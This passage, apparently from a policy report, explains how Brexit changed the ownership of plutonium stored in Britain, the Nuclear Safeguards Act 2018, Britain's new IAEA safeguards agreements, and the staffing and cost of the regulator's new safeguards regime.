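The stated purpose of this provision was to protect Euratom's common supply policy and the nuclear common market, including the level of safeguards. Without it, a German or Italian utility could have removed its plutonium from the Supply Agency's authority by leaving it in England.

The fourth paragraph confirms that existing holders keep their right to use and consume the material.

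For material with an EU owner, the arrangement almost reverses the old one. Before 2021, Euratom had the title and the utility had most of the practical benefits. Now the utility has the title and Euratom has the powers of an owner. The EU kept these powers rather than the title, presumably because it considered them more valuable. A catch-all clause also covers unlisted rights, which suggests that the EU's lawyers thought ownership gave the owner some real rights.

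The third paragraph was also the main thing the agreement added on ownership. World Nuclear News reported that Euratom's ownership would have ended even if Britain had left without a deal in March 2019. British operators would still have needed the Agency's approval for contracts involving an EU company.

Under Article 80, Britain alone is responsible for ensuring that everyone handles nuclear material in its territory according to the relevant treaties, whoever owns the material. This includes Italian and Japanese plutonium at Sellafield.

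### Three lots of plutonium

Three lots of plutonium in the same British stores show the effect most clearly. ONR counts 137.5 of the country's 140.9 tonnes in stores at reprocessing plants. The amounts below are national totals for the end of 2024, as summarised by IPFM. Any movement since 2021 is subject to British law and to any conditions that supplier countries have attached.

| | British body | Italian company | Japanese utilities |
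|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 116.8 tonnes (all British owners) | 1.58 tonnes | 21.713 tonnes |
| Legal owner until the end of 2020 | Euratom | Euratom | Probably the utilities |
| Legal owner from 1 January 2021 | The British body | The Italian company, until its sale to a British body in 2025 | The utilities |
| Who could move it before | The holder, but abroad only through the Supply Agency | The holder, but abroad only through the Supply Agency | The utilities, after notifying the Supply Agency |
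| Who may move it after | The owner | The owner, with Italian permission for exports outside the EU; Euratom may require deposit or arrange a sale | The owners; Euratom has no say |

A body such as the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which is responsible for cleaning up Britain's old nuclear sites, had the right to use the British lot of plutonium before the exit and now owns it outright. It no longer needs the Euratom Supply Agency's involvement to sell the plutonium to another British company.

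Ownership of the Japanese plutonium is harder to establish. Japanese utilities sent spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing, and the plutonium recovered from it has not yet gone back. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), about 21.7 tonnes was in Britain at the end of 2025, and in principle a plant outside Japan will make it into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for Japanese reactors. This looks like a case under Article 75(c) of the Euratom treaty, which covers material that a company inside the Community processes for a foreign customer and then returns. Euratom applies safeguards to such material but does not own it. On this reading, Euratom inspected the Japanese plutonium for years but never owned it, and the title did not change in 2020.

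This reading has two weaknesses. The Court's 2006 ruling was about enrichment, so applying it to reprocessing is an inference, though a reasonable one, since "processing" describes reprocessing at least as well as it does enrichment. The article also refers to material that the processor then returns, but the Japanese plutonium has remained in Britain long after the work finished. IPFM notes that the Sellafield plant that reprocessed oxide fuel closed in 2018.

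If the exemption did not apply, Euratom owned the plutonium until the end of 2020, when Article 83 gave it to whoever had the right of use, which would naturally be the utilities. A lawyer could object that the utilities did not hold this right, because the treaty grants it to "Member States, persons or undertakings", and the Court held in 2006 that a foreign company does not become a Euratom undertaking just by having uranium enriched or stored in the Community. But Britain declares the plutonium as foreign-owned and Japan declares it as its own, so neither government has reason to raise the point. Either way, Euratom has no powers over this plutonium under the third paragraph of Article 83, because Japan is not an EU state.

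On 26 February 2025, ministers announced that they had agreed to the NDA taking ownership of the 1.58 tonnes of Italian plutonium, along with about 700 tonnes of Italian reprocessed uranium. The Euratom Supply Agency had also agreed to the transactions, according to Hansard (2025). This fits Euratom's retained right to conclude supply contracts with buyers in Britain. A Euratom body therefore still had a part in the sale of plutonium inside Britain more than four years after the country left.

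Ministers said the revenue from the deal would cover the cost of managing the material, so the plutonium's Italian owner apparently paid the NDA to take ownership of it. Separated plutonium is expensive to store and hard to use. The sale raises the British-owned total to about 118.4 tonnes and reduces the foreign-owned total to about 22.5 tonnes, assuming no other changes. All but roughly 0.8 tonnes of the foreign-owned plutonium is Japanese, and IPFM's summary does not name the owners of the rest.

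Ownership also affects what happens to the plutonium next. Britain's decision in January 2025 to immobilise plutonium applied only to the stock it owns, as the announcement quoted by IPFM shows. The decision did not cover the Japanese plutonium stored in Britain, which Japan still plans to use as fuel.

### The inspection equipment

Euratom also owned equipment that its inspectors used at British sites, which Power Technology, an industry news site, listed as Sellafield, Dounreay, Sizewell, Capenhurst and Springfields. The British government recognised early that it would need to settle who owned this equipment and who was liable for it. In its July 2017 position paper, covered in World Nuclear News' *UK government charts legal route out of Euratom*, the government promised that all necessary safeguards equipment would be in place.

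Under Article 84 of the Withdrawal Agreement, Euratom's safeguards equipment became British property at the end of the transition period. Annex V sets out which equipment was covered, and Sudakovova notes that the annex in the 2018 draft also specified how to calculate the payment. Article 84 does not state a sum, but it required Britain to reimburse the EU for the equipment's value in the EU's consolidated accounts for 2020. Equipment usually loses book value as it ages, so Britain probably paid less than the equipment would have cost new. Britain also took on all of Euratom's liabilities and obligations for the equipment, which could matter when instruments in radioactive areas have to be removed.

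Under the withdrawal agreement, Britain had to pay for the inspection equipment, but the special fissile material passed to its new owners without a payment to Euratom. Power Technology wrongly included this material in the equipment that Britain had to pay for.

### Spent fuel and radioactive waste

Spent fuel and waste raised a question about liability more than ownership, because whoever is responsible for them must eventually dispose of them. Britain held spent fuel and waste from EU countries under old contracts, and EU countries held British waste.

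The UK government's *Technical note on Spent Fuel and Radioactive Waste* proposed that the country that generated spent fuel or radioactive waste should remain responsible for it, wherever it was. Britain accepted this for its own waste and asked EU states for the same assurance. It wanted the principle to cover EU material that arrived after the exit under earlier contracts, and asked for a way to resolve disputes about returning material. It also wanted to keep its right to send back waste from reprocessing, or an agreed equivalent.

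Article 85 secured only half of this. It applies parts of a 2011 EU directive to spent fuel and waste that Britain generated and that was in an EU country when the transition ended. It does not mention EU waste in Britain. The directive still binds EU governments as members, and both sides belong to the international Joint Convention on spent fuel and waste, which affirms the same principle. But Article 85 does not address Britain's question about how it could enforce that responsibility after leaving.

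### Ownership and possession

During the negotiations, some in the EU suspected Britain of threatening to send European nuclear waste back if there was no deal. *UK threatens to return radioactive waste to EU without nuclear deal*, a press report collected by India Environment Portal, quotes one diplomat as joking that the EU would have "the coastguard ready". The British department replied that the talks were about the "legal ownership not physical location" of nuclear materials, and that Britain and the owner would have to agree on commercial terms for what happened to the material afterwards.

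The transfer was easy because British operators already had the material and nobody proposed to take it from them. Euratom had never run the stores at Sellafield, so a few agreed paragraphs were enough to change the owner of more than a hundred tonnes of plutonium. If Euratom had kept the plutonium in its own vaults, Britain would have had to negotiate how much to take home and then move it under guard.

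Britain's physical possession of the material also limits the practical value of the remaining legal rights over it. Before 2021, the British authorities had to enforce any order to admit Euratom's inspectors. If Euratom now required an EU utility to move its plutonium from Sellafield to a supervised store in France, the utility would need British cooperation to remove and ship it. The deposit clause refers to Article 5 of the Withdrawal Agreement, in which both sides promise to carry out the agreement in good faith. An owner that wants to avoid such a move can do little except leave the plutonium where it is or, as the Italian company did, sell it to a British public body.

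## The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 and the new agreements with the IAEA

Ownership of the plutonium at Sellafield could be transferred on paper, but inspectors needed legal authority to enter the stores and demand the accounts. Until the end of 2020, that authority came from Euratom. A 2005 European Commission regulation set out the detailed duties of British companies, such as which records to keep and when to report. It applied in Britain automatically under the European Communities Act 1972, so Parliament had never needed to write its own version.

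Even ONR's supporting role depended on Euratom. According to *Legal background*, part of the government's explanatory notes to the new law, the Energy Act 2013 defined ONR's safeguards work by reference to Articles 77 to 85 of the Euratom treaty, the 1976 agreement with the IAEA and the 1998 protocol. None of the three would work once Britain left Euratom, so the country needed a domestic law that let ministers make new rules, and new agreements with the IAEA that did not involve Euratom.

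### What the Act does

The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018* contains almost no safeguards rules. It mostly gives the Secretary of State, the minister responsible, the power to make them. The government's reason, recorded in Hansard's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill (Fifth sitting)* (2017), was that the rules would be highly technical and detailed.

Section 1, the Act's main provision, amends the Energy Act 2013. It inserts a new section 76A, which allows the Secretary of State to make "nuclear safeguards regulations" to ensure that nuclear material, facilities and equipment are available only for civil activities, or to carry out an international safeguards agreement. The regulations may cover matters such as accounts, inspections, imports and the design of plants, and may create criminal offences. The Secretary of State must consult ONR first, unless the regulations simply enact ONR's own proposals.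 Both Houses of Parliament had to approve the first set, which became the 2019 Regulations. The regulations do not apply to anything done for defence purposes.

Section 1 also requires ONR to enforce the regulations, ensure that Britain complies with its safeguards agreements, and help to develop future obligations. ONR's inspectors gained the power to issue improvement notices ordering companies to correct safeguards breaches. The Act's schedule excludes the safeguards regulations from the provisions on prohibition notices, which order a company to stop an activity. The Act itself also has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to put a company under an administrator or take away its nuclear material. A new section 76B allows ministers to authorise or require ONR to pay part of companies' compliance costs.

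The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2018* brought the Act's rule-making powers into force on 26 October 2018 so that ministers could prepare the new rules early. Ministers left the old list of Euratom obligations in the Energy Act until the transition period ended.

### The objections to the ministers' powers

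The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee checks how much power each bill would give to ministers. Its *13th Report* (2018) covered the Nuclear Safeguards Bill, and peers took up the report's criticisms in later debates.

The bill had originally let ministers decide by regulation which activities counted as "civil", and therefore what the regime covered. The committee wanted the definition in the Act itself, and Lord Henley agreed and gave up the power. The definition now covers decommissioning and any activity "carried on for peaceful purposes", with electricity generation among the examples. Lord Hutton asked how anybody could generate electricity for a purpose that was not peaceful. "I have not got a clue," Henley replied, according to Hansard, and promised to write to him. One example is Calder Hall, Britain's first nuclear power station, which supplied the grid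 while making plutonium for weapons.

Section 2 was more contentious because it let the Secretary of State amend two Acts of Parliament, from 1978 and 2000, and a set of regulations from 2004. British lawyers call a minister's power to amend Acts a "Henry VIII power", after a king who legislated by proclamation. In Hansard's *Committee Debate* (2017), a defender of the clause told MPs that it would only change minor references, which were not worth Parliament's time.

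Baroness Vere, for the government, explained this more fully in Hansard's *Committee (2nd Day)* (2018). The two older Acts give IAEA inspectors legal cover for their work in Britain by citing particular articles of the agreements with the IAEA. The new agreements might number those articles differently, and Britain had not finished negotiating them, so Parliament could not put the right references into the bill.

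The committee accepted that ministers needed this power but saw no justification for making it permanent, and recommended a limit of two years. Parliament settled on five, so the power expired in October 2023. By then ministers had used it to amend the *Nuclear Safeguards and Electricity (Finance) Act 1978*, which now refers to the agreement of 7 June 2018. According to the government's *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2018), section 2 gave ministers no discretion to change the substance of the older laws. The section's wording is looser, allowing any amendment "in consequence of" an agreement with the IAEA, but a minister would have struggled to do much with it before the power expired.

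The committee also wanted a two-year limit on the Secretary of State's power to specify by regulation which international agreements count as "relevant", but the government refused. This power determines which agreements ONR must uphold and which ones safeguards regulations may implement. Vere argued that future trade agreements would bring new reporting duties and that Parliament could not pass an Act for each of them. When Lord Fox asked how many she expected, she could not say. She added that Parliament would still examine new treaties before ratification and that both Houses would have to approve each use of the power.

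The second of these protections is firmer than the first, because the Act covers agreements "whether or not ratified". It also covers undertakings that Britain gives the IAEA about the agency's guidance. This power has no expiry date, so it has outlasted the Henry VIII power.

### Replacing the three-sided agreement

The 1976 agreement could not continue after Britain's exit because it relied on Euratom for the accounts, and Euratom would no longer have authority over the British companies that supplied the figures. Henley told the Lords in March 2018 that both sides wanted the new agreements to keep the principles and scope of the old ones.

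The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved the main agreement on 6 June 2018. Britain and the agency signed it in Vienna the next day, together with a new Additional Protocol. The main text is the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), document INFCIRC/951. Article 25 allowed Britain to choose exactly when the agreement took effect, as long as it gave a month's notice. When Britain's exit date later moved from March 2019 to January 2020, the new agreement could still begin at the minute the old one ended.

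The agreement's preamble repeats the commercial motive that John Moore gave the Commons in 1983. The agreement lasts as long as Britain belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but either side may end it with six months' notice if, after consultation, that side considers it can no longer serve its purpose.

### What Britain offers for inspection

Under Article 1, Britain accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in facilities within the country, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". The agreement does not cover material in mining and ore processing, but it does cover uranium once the uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. Britain gives the IAEA a "Facilities List" of the places that hold the material and must keep the list up to date.

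The IAEA then selects facilities from the list for routine inspection. Britain cannot choose them, although it may ask for talks if it thinks the inspectors are concentrating too much on particular sites. Britain must still supply the accounts and design information for facilities that the IAEA does not select. Inspectors can visit these facilities for limited purposes, such as verifying Britain's opening accounts or checking material before export.

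The agreement limits how much the IAEA may inspect the selected facilities. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2018) measures material in "effective kilograms", which reflect how useful it would be in a weapon. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne enriched to 5% counts as 2.5 effective kilograms (1,000 × 0.05²).

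A facility with no more than five effective kilograms may receive one routine inspection a year. Above that, the limit depends on the type of facility, where E is the larger of its stock and its annual throughput in effective kilograms:

| Type of facility | Maximum routine inspection per year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is more |
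| Any other facility | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

A person-day is one inspector with access to a facility for up to eight hours. A plant handling 10 tonnes of plutonium has an E of 10,000, so the limit is 3,000 person-days, or ten inspectors working 300 days each. If the plant handles four times as much plutonium, the limit only doubles, to 6,000. If the plutonium is in a sealed store, the limit falls to 50 person-days, because inspectors can check the seals without measuring everything again.

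These are maximums, and the IAEA must keep its inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. It normally gives at least 24 hours' notice for plutonium and uranium of higher enrichment, and a week for other material, but may make some routine visits unannounced. On routine inspections, its inspectors have access only to agreed "strategic points" and the records, whereas Euratom's inspectors had much wider access. Britain may object to individual inspectors, though the IAEA's Board can take the matter up if repeated refusals impede inspections.

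If the IAEA cannot verify that material at a selected facility has stayed in civil use, its Board may call on Britain to remedy this. If Britain does not, the Board may report it to the United Nations Security Council, where Britain has a veto. Most other disputes can go to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding, but Britain cannot use arbitration to challenge a Board finding that the IAEA could not verify the material.

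### Withdrawals for national security

Britain may delete a facility from the list for national security reasons, or withdraw particular material from the agreement. In both cases it must notify the IAEA in advance, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period, does not require Britain to explain its security reasons and gives the IAEA no right to refuse. If Britain later decides it no longer needs to exclude material, it must tell the IAEA so that safeguards can apply to that material.

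Britain could legally take a large quantity of plutonium out of international safeguards by sending a letter, but its withdrawals have remained small. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2025 (from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025)* lists 29 notifications. Of these, 26 covered a total of 408 kilograms of depleted uranium, which was part of shielded containers that defence sites borrowed while replacing old radioactive sources. The other three covered about five grams of uranium, none of it enriched, and less than a milligram of material containing plutonium, all for laboratory analysis.

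ONR approves these notifications. Its page *Withdrawal from safeguards* explains that it publishes them every year in a format that dates from 2000. Publication would make a large withdrawal politically awkward, and supplier countries can forbid the withdrawal of material they have sold to Britain. The agreement with the IAEA adds only the requirement to give notice.

### The Additional Protocol

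Like its 1998 predecessor, the new Additional Protocol covers more than nuclear material. According to ONR's *Additional Protocol with the IAEA*, Britain must also report on nuclear research and specified imports and exports, and give the agency access to verify these reports.

Some of this information comes from organisations that hold no nuclear material, so ONR's accounts would not contain it. The government collects it under the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000, one of the statutes that section 2 of the 2018 Act allowed ministers to update. The UK now sends the IAEA a general declaration every year and a report on exports every quarter.

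### Sole responsibility and equivalence

The agreements with the IAEA and the Act, which does not mention Euratom's standard, would both have allowed Britain to adopt a much lighter domestic regime than Euratom's. In a December 2017 impact assessment, described in World Nuclear News' *UK regulator clarifies role for Nuclear Safeguards Bill*, the government compared a regime broadly equivalent to Euratom's with one that met the IAEA's standards through fewer and less intensive inspections. Ministers preferred the first because they thought it would better maintain the confidence of industry, the public and other countries.

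The Withdrawal Agreement turned this preference into an obligation. Article 80 makes Britain solely responsible for its obligations to the IAEA and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for the nuclear material left in the country, including its safety and physical protection. This meant that, at least between Britain and the EU, Euratom would not be responsible for a British failure.

Article 81 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* requires Britain to run a safeguards regime "offering equivalent effectiveness and coverage" to the one Euratom had provided. Coverage is fairly easy to judge, because Euratom had covered all civil nuclear material. Effectiveness is harder to judge, because the agreement does not specify a number of inspections or inspectors, or say how to compare two systems that work differently. The value of Euratom's methods was also disputed. Viscount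 Trenchard told the Lords that a representative of EDF considered the IAEA stronger on procedures and controls, and thought that Euratom put a great deal of effort into verification that might add nothing.

It is also unclear whether the standard can change. The Commission's draft of February 2018 referred to the safeguards that Euratom provided in Britain "until the end of the transition period". The final text omits these words and refers instead to the 1976 agreement with the IAEA. Euratom has provided no safeguards in Britain since 2020, so the natural reading is still that Britain must match what Euratom did up to then, but need not copy later improvements to Euratom's system.

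Article 81 does not name an enforcer, so the Withdrawal Agreement's general dispute procedure applies, and only Britain and the EU can use it. The EU would first raise its complaint in the Joint Committee, where the two sides manage the agreement. If they had not settled the matter within three months, the EU could request a panel of five arbitrators, whose ruling would be binding. If Britain did not comply, the panel could order it to pay a penalty. If it still did not comply, the EU could suspend some of its own obligations to Britain. The panel must refer questions of EU law, which for this purpose includes Euratom law, to the Court of Justice. The government had left Euratom partly to escape that court's jurisdiction, but the court could still rule on what Euratom's rules had required.

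The EU would also have difficulty gathering evidence. Article 81 gives it no right to inspect British sites or see their accounts, and the IAEA is not allowed to pass what it learns in Britain to another organisation. The EU would have to rely mainly on what ONR publishes and on what Britain reports under its separate trade agreement with Euratom. The duty is legally binding, but the EU could probably enforce it only against an obvious failure, such as a collapse in inspections or the exclusion of a whole class of sites.

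### Does Britain now inspect itself?

Before 2021, Euratom's inspectors covered all civil nuclear sites in Britain, and the IAEA inspected those it selected. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the national regulator, has since taken over from Euratom. The IAEA's role has hardly changed, so the sites it does not select no longer have international inspections.

| | Until the end of 2020 | Since then |
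|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate for all civil sites | Euratom | ONR |
| Sites the IAEA inspects routinely | Those it selects from Britain's list | Those it selects from Britain's list |
| Source of the IAEA's accounts | Euratom | ONR |
| Who can take action against the British government | The European Commission, through the Court of Justice; the IAEA's Board | The EU, through arbitration; the IAEA's Board |

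The main objection to this arrangement is that ONR, as a British public body, cannot provide oversight independent of the UK, however well it does its work. *Policy background* (2018), in the government's own explanatory notes, states as a fundamental principle of safeguards that oversight "is independent of the country". Euratom met that standard at every British site.

Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, raised a version of this objection in March 2018. He told the Lords that ONR would be "policing the UK" and needed more independence. He proposed making it a non-ministerial department, like the tax authority. Such departments usually receive their money directly from Parliament and answer to it. Henley thought this would make ONR less independent, because its staff would become civil servants inside the government. As a public corporation, ONR sets its own terms of employment, and the law restricts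 ministers' power to direct it and to dismiss its senior members. Henley relied mainly on a 2013 IAEA statement that the Energy Act would give ONR "de jure independence", reinforcing the independence it already had in practice. Hunt withdrew his amendment but still disagreed.

That evidence is weaker than Henley suggested. The IAEA made its statement when Euratom was still responsible for safeguards in Britain, so it was not assessing ONR as a replacement for foreign inspectors. Hunt and Henley were also discussing independence from ministers, which protects ONR from being told to overlook a problem at a particular company. Industry fees, which paid for more than 90% of ONR's budget by 2018, also give it some distance from the government. But ONR cannot stop the government from withdrawing material under the agreement. Henley himself told the Lords that the agreements with the IAEA bind the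 government rather than ONR.

The objection is strongest at Sellafield, which holds most of the plutonium and belongs to the state. ONR successfully prosecuted the site's operator over cyber security in 2024. But in the 2004 dispute over safeguards at the site, the European Commission issued its directive to the British government. ONR, which that government created, has no comparable power over it.

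How much Britain's loss of a supranational inspectorate matters depends on what inspectors are meant to detect. Britain already has nuclear weapons and plutonium for them, so it has little reason to divert civil material secretly, especially since its agreement with the IAEA allows it to withdraw material openly. Theft and poor accounting by operators are more realistic dangers, and a competent national regulator can look for both. Under the agreement, the IAEA decides how intensively to inspect partly by considering whether the national accounting system is independent of the companies that run the plants. The agreement does not mention independence from ministers. The United States, Russia and China have no supranational inspectorate either, which leaves France as the only recognised nuclear-weapon state with one.

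The IAEA provides the independent check that ONR cannot, but only at the facilities it selects. In 2025 these were four facilities on two sites, according to ONR, which regulates 67 material balance areas and more than 130 smaller holders. The IAEA has concentrated on the most sensitive material, and it has agreed with the government to add Sellafield's newer plutonium store when a plant for repackaging the plutonium opens in 2028. At most other places, the IAEA receives accounts that ONR has checked but does not routinely inspect the material.

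## Building a British safeguards inspectorate and what it cost

ONR began preparing in 2017, before Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act. Until then, its safeguards staff had only supported Euratom's work. They had until March 2019 to learn to inspect the plants and check the accounts themselves.

In September 2017 the government confirmed that it wanted the new regime to match Euratom's existing standards. This aim largely determined how many people ONR would need. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) agreed to pay for the work, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2018/19* (2019).

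### Recruiting inspectors and accountants

Dicks, Beaman and eight colleagues (2020), all of whom worked for ONR, recall in *Building A New State System Of Accountancy For And Control Of Nuclear Material* that ONR started "from a limited base". The project team hired people, advised the government on the new treaties and regulations, developed the reporting software, and worked out how to regulate safeguards alongside safety and security. It also had to turn a temporary project into a permanent part of ONR.

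According to BEIS's impact assessment for the new rules, *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), ONR thought it might need 30 to 35 people to match Euratom's standard. Besides inspectors, the team would include nuclear material accountants to check the figures operators send in, and specialists to manage the data and report it to the IAEA.

This was a small team for an organisation of about 600, but some doubted whether ONR could train the inspectors in time. Shortly before the Lords debated the Nuclear Safeguards Bill, Smith wrote that ONR needed 20 more inspectors and that training took five years. An inspector hired the day after the referendum would not have finished training until mid-2021. Smith also warned that the end of free movement could make it harder to recruit from abroad. In June 2018, ONR admitted to "a challenging timescale" but reported significant progress (*Annual report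 and accounts published*, 2018).

By February 2019 ONR had enough inspectors with warrants, which give them their legal powers, to meet Britain's international obligations, as it announced in *Regulating safeguards post Brexit* (2019). Smith's count of the inspectors needed could still be right, because it was for a regime similar to Euratom's, and ONR was claiming to be ready only for the lower standard that the IAEA required.

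### The reporting software

To replace Euratom's database, ONR developed the Safeguards Information Management and Reporting System (SIMRS). It combines operators' reports and produces the reports that Britain must send to the IAEA and to its partners in nuclear cooperation agreements.

The IAEA's deadlines are short. After an operator has physically checked the stock in a material balance area, ONR has 30 days to send the IAEA a list of what was there and a statement comparing it with the accounts. ONR must also report each month's stock changes within 30 days of the end of the month. If an operator files late or makes a mistake, ONR's accountants have to resolve the problem within the same 30 days.

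SIMRS came into use on 29 March 2019, the day Britain was originally due to leave. ONR spent £880,000 of BEIS's money on it in that financial year and planned to spread the cost over five years in its accounts. The money was unlikely to be wasted, because ONR expected the software to improve its existing work on operators' accounts whatever happened with Brexit.

SIMRS has needed continuing work. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records the release of version 6 during the year. ONR had also planned to finish transferring support for the system to its IT directorate by March 2026, but moved the deadline to the end of September.

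### A lower standard for a no-deal exit

If Britain had left without a deal in March 2019, Euratom's inspectors would have stopped work and ONR would have had to take over at once. ONR planned to meet only the IAEA's requirements at first and to reach Euratom's standard by January 2021.

For up to 21 months, Britain would have had a weaker regime than the one ministers had promised. The main loss would have been at sites the IAEA did not routinely inspect.

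ONR listed the March 2019 deadline as a strategic risk for 2018/19. By the end of that year it had given warrants to its first group of new safeguards inspectors and declared itself ready to meet the international standard. It kept safeguards on the list anyway, because nobody yet knew when or on what terms Britain would leave. The chief nuclear inspector, Mark Foy, wrote that ONR still had to complete the final phase, which was to match Euratom.

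ONR never had to operate at the lower standard, because the exit was delayed and the transition period then kept Euratom's inspectors in Britain until the end of 2020. BEIS had expected that ONR's recruits could train by shadowing those inspectors during such a period. ONR also tested its systems and procedures before it had to rely on them. The Covid-19 pandemic probably limited how much the recruits could learn on site in 2020, since ONR did much of its work remotely that year and visited sites only for urgent matters when infections peaked.

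The transition made the handover safer, but BEIS did not expect it to save money because ONR still had to recruit and train the same number of people. BEIS expected ONR to spend £27.6 million before taking over. Of this, £17.5 million was for the period from April 2019, when ONR would have a working team but Euratom would still be doing the inspections. Britain was also helping to pay for Euratom's inspectors then.

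ONR took over safeguards when the transition ended, after a project led by Mina Golshan, one of its senior officials. ONR sent its first full set of reports to the IAEA in early 2021, according to *Office for Nuclear Regulation Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021).

### What the government expected it to cost

BEIS's 2018 impact assessment covers the ten years from April 2017. It treats the period to December 2020 as the transition, which leaves a little over six years of normal running. ONR estimated its own costs. BEIS estimated operators' costs by asking companies that accounted for about 80% of British safeguards activity, measured by inspections, and scaling up their answers to cover the rest.

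The table gives BEIS's central estimates in 2017 prices.

| Item | One-off | Each year from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| ONR's work | £27.6m | £9.5m |
| IAEA inspections, including equipment | £0.9m | £0.9m |
| Operators, schools and hospitals | £1.3m | £0.15m |
| Total cost | £29.8m | about £10.5m |
| Saving on contributions to Euratom safeguards | none | £4.0m |

Six and a quarter years at £10.5 million a year comes to about £66 million. With the one-off costs, the total is about £95 million, against savings of £25 million. BEIS then discounted future amounts by 3.5% a year, the government's usual practice, because people value money more the sooner they have it. This reduced the costs to £84 million and the savings to £21 million, leaving a net cost of £63 million.

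BEIS estimated the net cost at £53 million to £74 million. The lower figure is its lowest estimate of costs (£78 million) minus its highest estimate of savings (£25 million), and the upper figure is its highest estimate of costs (£91 million) minus its lowest estimate of savings (£17 million).

Schools and hospitals appear in the table because some of them hold tiny amounts of nuclear material, for teaching physics or treating cancer. Euratom had informally left them alone. BEIS exempted schools but assumed that staff at all 8,900 schools and hospitals would spend about half a day reading the rules. This assumption was deliberately cautious, since many probably had no nuclear material.

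### Compared with staying in Euratom

The £63 million is the extra cost compared with remaining under Euratom's safeguards. BEIS called remaining "not a feasible option" but used it as its main point of comparison.

Most of the yearly difference in cost came from how Britain had paid for Euratom. BEIS estimated that Euratom spent about £31 million a year on safeguards across the EU. About 26% of its inspection days were in Britain, so the work there cost around £8.1 million. Britain paid through the EU budget, and had recently contributed between 10.6% and 15.6% of it. On that basis, Britain paid only £3.3 million to £4.9 million a year towards safeguards, and the other members covered about half the cost of inspections in Britain.

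ONR expected to spend between £8.6 million and £10.5 million a year. The additional annual cost was between £3.7 million (£8.6 million less £4.9 million) and £7.2 million (£10.5 million less £3.3 million), with a central estimate of £5.5 million. About £4.1 million of that was the loss of the other members' subsidy, and the other £1.4 million was because ONR's regime would cost more to run than Euratom's work in Britain.

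ONR's running cost was higher than Euratom's because Euratom could spread its management costs over inspections in all the member states, while ONR had only one country. ONR could offset some of the extra cost by using the offices and support staff it already had for safety and security. BEIS was unsure how much this would offset, so it tested costs 10% above and below ONR's estimate.

The size of the saving depends on assuming that Britain would have kept paying through the EU budget. If Britain had left the EU but stayed in Euratom, it would have had to negotiate a separate contribution. The other governments might well have asked it to cover the full £8.1 million, in which case ONR's regime would have cost only about £1.4 million a year more than staying. The assessment also includes £0.9 million a year for IAEA inspections, which Euratom's budget had covered.

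### Compared with having no safeguards

BEIS also expected that if Britain left Euratom without a replacement, nuclear trade would stop and nuclear power stations would close once they ran out of fuel. Coal and gas plants would fill most of the gap at first, raising prices and emissions. New nuclear stations would probably never open, and the disruption would affect a civil and defence nuclear industry that employed about 87,000 people.

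BEIS did not put a total price on this, and did not need to. The civil nuclear energy sector had contributed £3.5 billion to the economy in 2014 alone, so even a short closure would have cost far more than £63 million. The comparison is a good argument for setting up a British regime once the country had decided to leave Euratom, but it does not help judge whether leaving was worthwhile, because staying in would have prevented the same losses.

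A comparison with the lighter regime that met only the IAEA's requirements would have been more useful to ministers deciding what kind of regime to build. BEIS had considered that option when it assessed the Act, but left it out of the new assessment because the government had committed to Euratom's standard. BEIS described the extra administrative cost of the higher standard as "minor" but did not say there how much of ONR's £9.5 million a year was due to it.

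### Moving the cost to operators

The 2018 assessment assumed that taxpayers would go on paying for safeguards. This was unusual for ONR, which relied almost entirely on fees. In July 2020 Helen Shirley-Quirk, BEIS's director for nuclear, wrote to tell the industry that the government would fund the regime until March 2022. The letter, *Funding arrangements for the UK's new nuclear safeguards regime until March 2022* (2020), promised proposals for the longer term.

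The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) opened its *Consultation on Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations* (2020) on 15 December 2020, two weeks before the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over safeguards. BEIS wanted operators to pay safeguards fees from April 2022. The accompanying impact assessment, *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020), put the cost of the regime at £123 million over the following ten years.

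That figure looks much higher than the earlier forecast because BEIS calculated it differently. ONR expected to use 7,242 working days a year at £980 each, or about £7.1 million. If a full-time employee works about 220 days a year, that is equivalent to 33 people, in line with the original estimate of 30 to 35. BEIS then added training, IT and legal costs, allowed for inflation, and increased the result by 20% because officials tend to underestimate costs. The forecast rose from about £11 million in 2022/23 to £14 million in 2031/32. Almost half was for inspection and assessment, and about 40% for accountancy.

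BEIS also estimated how much each operator would pay if ONR charged everybody.

| Operator | Forecast fees over ten years | Does the British government own it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sellafield | £59m | Yes |
| Capenhurst | £26m | No, by BEIS's classification |
| Dounreay | £9m | Yes |
| EDF | £9m | No |
| Springfields | £9m | No |
| Magnox | £6m | Yes |
| Small holders of nuclear material | £6m | No, by BEIS's classification |

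Sellafield, Dounreay and Magnox belong to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, so about £74 million of the fees would move from one part of the public sector to another. BEIS preferred to exempt small holders, which meant the fees would relieve the government of only about £44 million over the decade. The change would save the country as a whole nothing, because the work would cost the same whoever paid for it.

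The main argument for charging operators was consistency, since they already paid ONR for safety and security regulation. BEIS also thought that fees would encourage the large operators to cooperate. ONR would divide its overheads according to the time its staff spent on each operator, so a company that was slow to answer questions would pay more.

If they expected a bill, small holders of nuclear material, such as universities and small businesses, might not tell ONR about their material or might stay away from workshops that explained the rules. Small holders accounted for about 5% of the costs, so exempting them was a cheap way to avoid this problem.

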